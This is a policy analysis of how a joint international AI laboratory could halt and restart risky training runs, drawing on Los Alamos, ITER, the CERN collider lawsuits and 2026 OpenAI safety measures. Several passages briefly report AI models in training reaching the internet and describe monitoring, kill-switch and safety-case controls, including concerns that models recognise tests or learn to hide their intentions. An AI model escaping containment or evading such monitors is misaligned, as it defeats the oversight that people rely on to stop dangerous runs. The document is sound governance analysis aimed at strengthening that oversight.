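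They also disagreed about the cause. In November 2024 a NASA advisory committee reported, after talks with its Russian counterpart, that the Russians blamed metal fatigue from tiny vibrations, while NASA suspected several causes, including pressure and mechanical stress, according to Behind the Black's *NASA reveals that it and Russia disagree about the danger*. Roscosmos considered it unrealistic that the tunnel would break apart, but NASA feared a "catastrophic failure", as the committee's chair, Bob Cabana, put it in *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years*.

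Roscosmos seemed to have been right in March 2026, when a NASA official told Congress that there were no more leaks, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air*. But in the first week of June the leak returned at two pounds of air a day, and Roscosmos found new suspected leak sites.

On 5 June Roscosmos began preparing to cut a bracket so that its crew could reach one of the air leaks. NASA thought the method could weaken the structure nearby. It sent five astronauts, one of them Russian, into a docked SpaceX capsule that could take them home, but did not stop the repair. Roscosmos later paused the repair to take more measurements, which NASA says it "strongly supported". The astronauts came out after about two hours. Roscosmos said there had been no immediate threat to the crew, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts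 take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Neither agency has said whether the order to shelter influenced the pause.

The model of strategic halts would not predict a false alarm here. The station costs NASA about $4.1 billion a year, or $11 million a day, and NASA has no station of its own that would give it an advantage while the joint one stands idle. Closing the hatch for good would hurt Roscosmos more, so if self-interest affected either side, it probably made Roscosmos too relaxed about the cracks. The official reports do not show that it did. Engineers can honestly disagree about cracked metal, and their conclusions may match their agencies' interests by coincidence.

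A rule that punished unconfirmed alarms would have worked badly. A panel might have decided in March 2026 that NASA had exaggerated, but the leak returned three months later. Even now nobody knows whether the tunnel was ever close to failing. A joint laboratory's council would usually have to judge a halt under similar uncertainty, with less measurable evidence than pounds of lost air.

NASA's precautions were also easy to believe because much of the disruption fell on NASA itself. It interrupted its own astronauts' work, and in June 2025 it postponed a private mission to the station, apparently to check that recent repairs had held. A partner that only asks others to stop will find it harder to prove its sincerity.

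### Remedies for abuse

The laboratory could require the member that calls a halt to name the job, the time and what it saw, so that the others could check the claim in the logs. A false claim would be riskier because the others would be more likely to detect it. The requirement would also help sincere members, because the judgement of the other eight is useful only if they have looked at the same event. The member should have to provide this evidence only after the stop, within a few hours. A state acting on secret intelligence will struggle to do so.

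A duty to provide evidence for a halt does not work if nobody admits to the halt. A member could use a stop key hidden in the chips and pass the halt off as a hardware fault. To catch such chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If a factory inserted 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device.

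Penalties like those in the inspection treaties could also deter an honest member from reporting a danger. A small member with a 5% share would bear $250 million of the losses from a $5 billion accident. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the others will wrongly impose the $980 million penalty, its expected penalty for speaking up is $98 million. Considering only its own losses, it would do better to keep quiet unless it believes an accident is at least 39% likely, although a week's halt is worthwhile for the members together when the likelihood is about 0.7%.

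The $980 million penalty would also be hard to collect. It is roughly half the cost of a 5% share in the laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose. A member could forfeit part of its share, but a government facing such a loss might leave the laboratory instead. The council should probably reserve large penalties for fabricated evidence, which is easier to prove than a bad motive, and impose none for a mistaken alarm.

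Short halts need much smaller penalties because the member calling them gains less. At $35 million a day, half an hour is worth about $730,000 to that member. But a member can call one short halt after another. To prevent this, a cooling-off period would bar a member from calling another halt for some time after the council declines to confirm one, unless a second member joins the call.

The cooling-off period has to be fairly long. A member that called a three-day halt every 30 days would stop the laboratory for 36 days a year and gain $1.26 billion before any penalties. With 90 days between halts, it would gain $420 million. The exception that lets a second member call a halt is important because a real danger might arise the day after a false alarm. In the model, at least one of the other eight members would notice a real danger 99.9% of the time, so a cooling-off period that applied only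 to the member that had called the halt would reduce safety very little.

A matching standstill is the strongest remedy in the model because it removes the advantage a member could gain over the others by calling a halt. Similar large runs in that member's own country would have to stop for as long as the laboratory's run does, so the other members would lose nothing beyond the laboratory's own delay. If the rule also stopped such runs in every other member country, no member could gain on another, but countries outside the laboratory would gain on all of them.

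A standstill works only if governments can order their companies to stop and inspectors can confirm that they have. A state that calls a sincere halt also gives up more under a standstill, especially if it has large AI companies. That may be acceptable, since such a state also has the most to gain from a false alarm. A short exemption would help by letting a member suspend the laboratory's run for a day or so without stopping work at home.

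Some states might want the power to halt the laboratory without accepting the standstill. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in which four of five countries agree to decide by majority vote whether to go ahead with a geoengineering project, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They think it may be fair to exclude the fifth, partly because this gives it a reason to accept the group's decision. A laboratory could likewise limit voting on a longer halt to members that accept the standstill. The others could still send evidence to the director, who can stop the run.

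## How long a halt lasts and who may restart the work

OpenAI's first halt of July 2026 failed because agents were back on the internet within a day of the company resuming its cyber tests.

Whoever can order a restart decides how long a halt lasts. If the director can order one alone, the safety board can stop a run only for as long as the director agrees. If one member state can block every restart, it can close the laboratory without winning a vote to close it.

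### Four rules for ending a halt

If the council stops a run for seven days and the halt lapses unless renewed, the run restarts on the eighth day without anyone having to argue for it. Members who want to keep it stopped carry the burden of proof and must find votes and evidence in time. Absent or divided members help the work resume, so the rule errs towards letting dangerous runs continue. Expiring chip licences have the opposite effect, because the chips stop unless the licence is renewed. The laboratory could also delay handing over its logs until the halt expires. The advantage of automatic expiry is that a halt sought for strategic reasons ends unless the state behind it keeps winning votes. The council has to be able to meet before the expiry date. The Seabed Authority's council did not meet before the measures against Greenpeace ran out.

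If the halt instead lasts until the council lifts it, the laboratory has to show that the work is safe enough to resume. Absent members then prolong the halt, so this rule errs towards keeping safe runs stopped. If lifting the halt takes a large majority, a minority can keep a safe run stopped indefinitely.

A compromise is to let a few members stop the work but require more votes to renew the halt, which keeps the burden of proof on the halt's supporters. In the earlier model, where each of nine members recognises a dangerous run 60% of the time, a three-vote threshold stops 97.5% of dangerous runs. If renewal takes five votes and nobody changes their mind, about a quarter of those runs restart. But if members use the halt to investigate, and each then has an 80% chance of recognising the danger, at least five will vote to renew the halt in 98% of dangerous cases. The higher threshold is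 therefore reasonable only if the first halt produces better evidence.

The laboratory could also forbid the body that stopped the work from restarting it alone. If the safety board ordered a halt, it would need the director's agreement to end it, and vice versa. This protects a board whose members are pressured to reverse their decision. Suppose that each body would clear 30% of dangerous runs and refuse 20% of safe ones. If they judge independently, requiring both to approve a restart would let through only 9% of dangerous runs but block 36% of safe ones.

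| Rule | Who must make the case | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Halt lapses unless renewed | Those who want to keep the work stopped | Misses |
| Halt stands until lifted | Those who want to restart | Long false alarms |
| Renewal needs more votes than the first stop | Those who want to keep the work stopped, to more members each time | Misses, increasingly |
| Stopping body cannot restart alone | Those who want to restart, to two bodies | Long false alarms |

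### The plutonium pause at Los Alamos

A halt at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico lasted until the laboratory's owner was satisfied. The laboratory's Plutonium Facility, PF-4, is the only place in the United States that can make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In 2013 a private contractor ran the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, much as a company might run a joint AI laboratory for its member states.

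In June 2013, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, found nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory stored in a workstation in violation of the rules for preventing an accidental chain reaction. The laboratory first paused work in that room. On 27 June its director, Charles McMillan, extended the pause to the whole plutonium facility, PF-4 (Los Alamos Study Group, *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4*, 2014). Laboratory staff could still move and process material when necessary to leave it safe and stable (Davis and Verhaagen, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013*, 2013).

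The underlying problem was a shortage of analysts who specialised in preventing chain reactions. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016), only two remained when the pause began, and the contractor estimated that it needed about 25. Workers had also been breaking the safety rules more often.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) wrote to the Secretary of Energy that some of the deficiencies were long-standing and indicated flaws in federal oversight. This made the restart awkward because those same overseers would have to approve it. The laboratory had also paused the facility in 2007 and checked its safety limits before resuming each operation. Six years later, it still had to update about a fifth of its safety evaluations, according to Held (2013), then acting head of the NNSA.

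Held wrote that the pause would continue until the NNSA was "fully satisfied". The director or a senior manager he chose could authorise restarts one procedure at a time, after documented reviews. Work with large amounts of plutonium or with solutions also needed independent verification, so the laboratory could restart only the less risky work by itself. OpenAI also restarted in stages in August 2026, giving priority to moving safety and alignment research into secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

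Held's plan set targets for the first 30 days, the end of September and the end of December 2013, and left the remaining operations for later. In July 2015 the laboratory was aiming to restart operations by the end of September 2016 (Bradley 2015, *LANL Aims to Restart PF-4 Ops by End of FY 2016*). According to the Los Alamos Study Group, by June 2016 the NNSA still had not approved a plan for the readiness check on the last group of operations. The laboratory stopped taking apart ageing weapon cores for testing, and making new ones, for roughly four years.

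Federal teams spent about ten days checking each of two groups of operations in 2015, after the laboratory had spent two years preparing. The Department of Energy's review found that the restarted work was safe, that procedures and training had improved greatly, and that lower limits on material gave extra protection. But the contractor had still not worked out which parts of its safety programme met the rules, and it had sharply cut the resources for maintaining standards in the operations already running.

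The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* cites a 2013 internal estimate that idling the facility cost more than a million dollars a day in lost productivity, but adds that the exact cost to taxpayers is unclear. At a million dollars a day, a complete three-year standstill would cost about $1.1 billion, but the facility restarted in stages, so the loss may have been smaller. The pause also delayed the reconciliation of the laboratory's nuclear material records (Los Alamos Field Office, 2016). A halt can interrupt work that protects people, so the order should list the work that must continue.

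A joint AI laboratory could easily repeat the staffing mistake. If it has too few people who can judge whether a model is safe, its halts will last until it hires more. It would also face more pressure to restart early than PF-4 did, because rival AI companies would keep training during a halt, whereas no competitor could make pits while PF-4 was idle.

### Evidence for a restart

The body that approves a restart needs to know what went wrong, whether the laboratory has fixed it, whether the fix works and what risk remains.

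People from outside the halted project should write the root-cause report, which explains what went wrong. At Los Alamos, a manager from chemistry and life sciences led the investigation with a team from outside the Plutonium Facility (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 30, 2013*). Investigators studying a model might leave out one component of its training to see whether the bad behaviour disappears, or run the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often the behaviour recurs.

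A fix may have to reach beyond the laboratory's own systems. Before resuming training in October 2026, OpenAI had agents attack its new barriers, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February without knowing that the bug was a security risk, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times.

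New tests usually require staff to run the model that caused the alarm, so a halt should permit testing on isolated computers. A clean result is reassuring but doesn't prove the model is safe. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious flaw remains, and that testers would find it 80% of the time if it did. After one clean test, the chance that the flaw remains is 17%. After a second clean test by a team that works independently, it is about 4%.

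A safety case brings this evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training reached the internet, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because surprises at each new level of ability make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

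The documentation would have to cover how the laboratory trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Staff and AI agents would review the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises tests, and crossing a set threshold would block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can edit. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

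According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague must write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case for a training run, and the training team must answer it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. A senior leader is accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, with consequences in performance reviews. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

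These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to train, and a single sceptical reviewer can keep a run stopped. But all the reviewers are senior staff at the company that wants the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a laboratory would need other rules for restarting staff use or public release.

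OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. The company was still putting them into practice, so it is unclear whether the restarted runs had complete safety cases or who approved them.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that checks whether each research job may keep using a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any job involving AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and that staff or monitors can cut off a job's access within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses access. A stop applies to a job's own identification number, so a researcher could perhaps restart the same work as a new job unless OpenAI also suspended the safety case.

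On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In a joint laboratory, assessors like these could check the safety case before training restarts, and the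 member states could insist on reading the full report.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One reason it gave for common standards was that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Such standards would also help a joint laboratory, because its members would have less reason to hurry a restart if outside companies had to meet the same test.

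### A timeline from stop to restart

The following timeline is an illustration, not a rule that any laboratory uses. It assumes a council of nine members with one vote each. The work stays stopped by default while the facts are unclear, and the halt later lapses unless enough members renew it.

| Time limit | Decision | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A monitor or shift operator suspends the job | Not applicable |
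| 30 minutes | Duty staff restart the job if they can show that the alarm was false and a safety board engineer co-signs | Work stays stopped |
| Hour 6 | Director confirms the halt, or lifts it with the board engineer's signature, and sends the evidence to all members | Work stays stopped |
| Hour 72 | Safety board reports its finding; if it sees no danger, it and the director can restart the job together | Work stays stopped and the council takes over |
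| Hour 120 | Council can extend the halt to day 19 with three votes | Halt lapses |
| Day 12 | Laboratory submits the root-cause report, fix, test results and safety case | Halt stands and later deadlines move back |
| Day 17 | Safety board reports on the safety case | Council votes without the report |
| Day 19 | Council can renew the halt for 30 days with five votes | Halt lapses and the job restarts under the safety case |

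Suppose a monitor detects at two in the morning that a model has reached an outside address, and suspends the job. The half-hour limit is demanding but realistic. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it. In our example, the duty staff cannot explain the connection, and the director confirms the halt early that morning.

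By hour 72 the board's engineers have reproduced the problem. At hour 120 four members vote to continue the halt. The laboratory traces the behaviour to a badly designed training task, returns to an earlier checkpoint, closes the route and submits its safety case on day 12. Outside testers cannot get through the closed route, and the board accepts the case on day 17. Only two members vote to renew the halt, so it lapses on day 19 and training resumes. If all 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example had stood idle at $2 an hour, the halt would have cost $91.2 million.

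The deadlines move back when the safety case is late, so the laboratory cannot end a halt by delaying. The board also has a deadline, so it cannot prolong a halt by never finishing its review. The procedure is weakest on day 19, when four members who still see danger cannot renew the halt. The council could keep the threshold at three whenever the board has rejected the safety case, which would give the board's judgement some weight without letting the board stop the work indefinitely.

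Three allied members could also keep a safe run stopped until day 19 if the board could not rule out danger by hour 72. In the earlier example, a state that gains a net $35 million a day from a strategic halt would have gained $665 million by then. To limit this gain, the matching standstill in the members' own programmes could begin at hour 120, when a longer halt first takes effect. After two renewals, the council should have to either abandon the run or state what evidence would let it resume. Otherwise the halt could become permanent without anyone voting for that.

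## Halts imposed from outside by host states, courts and home governments

When a joint laboratory's council lets a run resume, the laboratory still depends on governments, regulators and courts that can act without a vote in the council. The government of the country where the computers stand can leave the power off. A regulator can withhold a permit, a court can issue an injunction ordering the laboratory to stop, and a member state can call its engineers home.

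### What a host state controls

A laboratory that uses gigawatts of power needs a large grid connection or its own power station, and the host government can shut down either. Belfield expects a frontier run to need five gigawatts in 2030, about 40 times the power demand of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law article about attempts to stop the collider, puts the collider's demand at about 120 megawatts, roughly what all the households in Geneva use.

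Cutting the power to halt a training run also stops every other job on the site, perhaps including the monitoring that staff need to work out what went wrong, and it leaves the weights unlocked.

A host state can normally use the gentler method of enforcing its safety laws. But international organisations often have immunity from action by national courts and officials, because otherwise the host could control something that belongs to all the members. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from legal process and make its grounds, buildings and archives inviolable.

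CERN's immunity covers only its official activities, and only in states that have agreed to it. Johnson found nothing that would protect CERN in an American court. Organisations with immunity usually have to offer private parties another way to settle disputes. Switzerland requires CERN to provide "appropriate methods of settlement", and France requires arbitration for non-contractual disputes. But CERN controls the form of the arbitration, so Johnson doubts it would help anyone who wanted to stop an experiment.

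The United States offers less protection by default. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that US general law on international organisations gives them the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity there. Selling access to a model would probably count as commercial activity, so the laboratory could be sued over it unless its founding treaty granted broader immunity. A private company that trained the model for the laboratory would normally have no immunity of its own.

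### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Opponents in several countries went to court to stop the collider because they feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. The great majority of physicists saw no danger.

In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and the US agencies that had helped pay for its Large Hadron Collider. They argued that an American environmental law required the government to study the risks first. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) notes that the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The judge decided that this was too little money and control for the law to apply, and dismissed the case on 26 September 2008. By then the collider had broken down after nine days of operation,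 according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009).

In August 2010, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of Wagner's lawsuit against CERN over the Large Hadron Collider. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the ruling, which held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue. The judges added that Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, and that a decision in his favour would not have affected the collider.

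A Swiss court dismissed another case in 2008 because of CERN's immunity. Opponents also asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order to suspend the collider. The court refused three days after they filed the complaint, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*. Johnson adds that the court refused in a short email that gave no reasons. As of late 2009, he knew of no court that had ruled on the danger itself.

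A German woman living in Zürich sued her own government instead of CERN. She wanted Germany to use its CERN membership to have the collider's energy limited to levels that older machines had already reached. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in BVerfG (2010), but held that if research could have apocalyptic consequences, the current state of science must practically rule them out. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. However, a plaintiff has to explain coherently how the harm could happen, and cannot just demand that the government disprove a warning. The judges reasoned that people could otherwise block any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

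An AI laboratory might be easier to challenge under this standard, because many AI researchers publicly discuss how advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and a plaintiff could point to real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But German courts mostly leave it to the government to assess disputed science. The Constitutional Court also did not decide whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation it belongs to.

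Even a successful plaintiff might achieve little, because a court that ordered Germany to vote for a halt in Forethought's project would be directing less than 2% of the votes. If each founder had a stop key, however, the same court could stop the whole project by ordering Germany to use its key.

### What a judge would have to decide

A court that could hear the case would still have to judge the danger. Johnson thinks American courts could stop an activity because of a small chance of many deaths, though they rarely do. He cites a 1946 case about a coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge considered a deadly accident too unlikely to justify an injunction, but the appeals court held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

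A preliminary injunction stops an activity until the trial ends, which can be years later. Under one version of the American test, the plaintiff must raise serious questions and show that refusing the injunction would do much more harm than granting it. The end of the world would be a far greater harm than any delay to an experiment, so the outcome depends on whether the questions are serious. The hearing can take place within ten days, and Johnson doubts that a judge could evaluate the physics in that time. Nearly every expert witness would also have a personal stake, fearing for either their career or their life.

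Claims about AI risks are somewhat easier to examine than the claim that the collider would destroy the Earth, which nobody could test safely. Staff can test on isolated computers whether a model can break into other systems. The judge would still need independent experts, but many would come from the laboratory or its competitors.

A company that wanted to slow the laboratory could also pay for a lawsuit. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, an injunction that idled them all for a year would cost the laboratory about $1.75 billion. The council's penalties for strategic halts wouldn't apply, since the company isn't a member.

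### ITER and the French regulator

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, belongs to China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It is an international organisation like CERN, but its founding agreement requires it to follow French nuclear safety law.

French law lets the nuclear regulator, ASN, set hold points, stages that ITER may not pass without ASN's consent. The one that caused trouble came before ITER could weld together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion plasma. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022), by ITER's head of safety and quality, explains that ITER needed consent for this step, which it considers irreversible.

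ITER applied on 1 February 2021 to begin assembling the tokamak equipment inside the cryostat, and the regulator, ASN, refused on 25 January 2022. *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022) gives the reasons. ITER expected more neutron radiation than it had designed the installation for, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight the foundations would have to carry. Its model of the building left out recent design changes and the fact that the concrete base had come away from some of its earthquake supports. The first two vessel sections also had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding method might not work.

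Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* describes ASN's intervention as an order to halt assembly, but the French nuclear regulator only had to withhold its consent. ASN also urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sections that would be hard to reverse, and suggested a thorough design review with outside help.

The hold's effect on the schedule is hard to measure. Perrier wrote a month later that it had not yet caused a delay, because preparing the second section would take several more months. ASN's report for 2022 says the regulator still wanted a new file with a finished design before it would lift the hold. Meanwhile, ITER had discovered a separate problem with cooling pipes and had to remove a module it had already installed, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. Nuclear News' *Stress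 corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) reported that by December ITER was about to abandon its plan to start the reactor in 2025. In its annual report, ITER also blames the pandemic and the difficulty of making and assembling parts that nobody had made before. The hold may have saved time, because without it ITER might have welded the faulty sections together before finding the cooling problem.

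The regulator took 358 days to answer ITER, which could continue with other work while it waited. An AI laboratory would also need to keep working while it waited, by applying for consent to the next training run during the current one.

### Orders to withdraw a model

A government can also act on a laboratory through the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail and also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Cyber Security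 News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on a 2018 export-control law.

The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The department lifted the order on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what had technically changed.

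An order restricting access by nationality could make a joint laboratory's work less safe. An American contractor could keep training a model with American staff while shutting out the foreign engineers, safety board members and duty officers who might otherwise stop the run. The founding treaty would therefore need to exempt the laboratory's staff and inspectors from member states' export controls.

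The EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could keep a joint laboratory's model from European customers but probably could not stop the training run.

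It is less clear whether these powers would reach a laboratory founded by treaty. The act exempts international organisations when they use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, which suggests that it otherwise applies to them. The treaty could still give the laboratory immunity from inspections and fines. EU governments that signed such a treaty might be breaking EU law, because they cannot use treaties with each other to avoid it.

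The European Future AI Initiative's laboratory would probably have no such immunity, since the plan is for a non-profit owned by a public consortium. Because it would have little turnover, its maximum fine would be €15 million, about what three or four days of idle machines cost in the earlier example.

### When a member withdraws its contribution

Forethought thinks American allies could threaten, among other things, to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects and to sell chip-making equipment to China instead. A member of a joint laboratory could use similar threats to demand a halt, but most of these threats would work slowly. A run under way already has its chips, and withholding money has no effect until the next payment is due. If a state that paid 10% of the budget proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues held back three months' contribution, the laboratory would lose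 about €250–290 million, or 2.5% of a year's budget, which it could probably cover from reserves.

Withdrawing staff could halt a run much faster. If only one member's engineers understood the monitoring system, the laboratory might have to stop as soon as they left. ITER has a similar weakness because its members supply components as well as money. The EU provides 45% of their contributions, according to Physics Today, and Nuclear News lists the war in Ukraine among the causes of uncertainty. A joint laboratory could reduce the risk by training people from at least two member states for every essential job.

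The table compares the outside routes. The times are estimates, except where the examples above supply them.

| Route | What it stops | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state cuts the power | Everything on the site | Minutes | Does not lock the weights or reach other sites |
| Regulator withholds consent | The next stage of work | Immediate at a hold point | Covers only stages chosen in advance |
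| Court issues an injunction | Whatever the order names | Days at best | Immunity, and judges' difficulty with the evidence |
| Home government restricts exports | Foreigners' access | Hours | The contractor can keep training |
| European Commission has a model withdrawn | Supply in the EU | Weeks or months | Probably does not reach training |
| Member withdraws | Staff, money or future chips | Days for staff, months for the rest | Existing machines keep running |

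### Half the computers in the United States

Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on immunity or on the host states' laws. Even with such a clause, the United States could physically switch off the half of the project's computers on its territory. The other founders might accuse it of breaking the treaty, but the computers would stay off during the dispute. Congress could also make the shutdown legal within the United States, because American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

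The other founders might try to continue on their own half of the computers, at roughly half the speed. But if unlocking the stored weights required all nine founders' shares of the key, the United States could prevent this by withholding its share. No other founder would have as much power as a host, since each would have only about 6% of the chips on average.

A host can also keep a run going when everyone else wants it to stop, by expelling the other founders' officers and restoring any electricity that their kill switches had cut. This is more worrying than a host's ability to stop a run, because continuing a dangerous run could harm people in every member state and beyond, while an unnecessary stop mostly wastes money.

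### Spreading the sites

Spreading the computers over more countries makes it harder for one host to control the project, but only if a run can continue after losing any one site. Suppose each of nine hosts has a 2% chance of shutting its site in a given year, independently of the others. If a run needs all nine sites, the chance that it stops is about 17%, compared with 2% if everything is in one country. If it can survive losing one site but not two, the chance falls to about 1.3%.

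Spreading a laboratory's sites across countries also exposes it to more courts. Johnson argues that CERN exposed itself to lawsuits in Illinois by having Fermilab, a US government laboratory there, process some of its collider's data. A joint laboratory with data centres in nine countries might need a separate set of immunities in each.

The location of each run matters more than the overall split of computing capacity among countries. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so the laboratory would probably keep most runs within a single site. If it did frontier training in the Netherlands or Japan and used the American sites to serve customers, the United States could no longer stop a frontier run, or keep one going, simply by controlling the building. Washington would probably object, especially if American companies supplied most of the technology.

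### Headquarters agreements and an outside regulator

A headquarters agreement is a treaty in which a host state promises an international organisation certain protections. The agreement between the United States and the United Nations commits American authorities to use their powers to keep the UN's headquarters supplied with electricity and other public services. A similar agreement for a joint laboratory could require the host to admit every member's officers and limit the host's emergency halts to a few days unless the council confirmed them. It should also bar the host from restarting work that the laboratory had stopped.

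Such promises are hard to enforce. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly considered this a breach of the headquarters agreement and moved the debate to Geneva, but a laboratory could not move a data centre in the same way.

The members could instead agree on an outside regulator, as ITER's members did when they accepted French nuclear safety law. The laboratory might need the regulator's consent before each larger run, with a decision due in a few weeks rather than the year allowed for ITER. The regulator would need its own engineers and access to the same evidence as the safety board.

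Choosing the regulator would be harder than at ITER. France already had a nuclear regulator and would gain no obvious lead over the other members by halting the reactor. If most of the laboratory's computers were in the United States, an American regulator might go easy on a run that the government wanted, or hold up one that threatened American companies. Inspectors chosen by all the members would be more neutral, but they would have no police and no control over the power supply. The headquarters agreement could require the host to cut the power when the inspectors ordered it, and member states' officers could have a separate way to cut it if the host refused.
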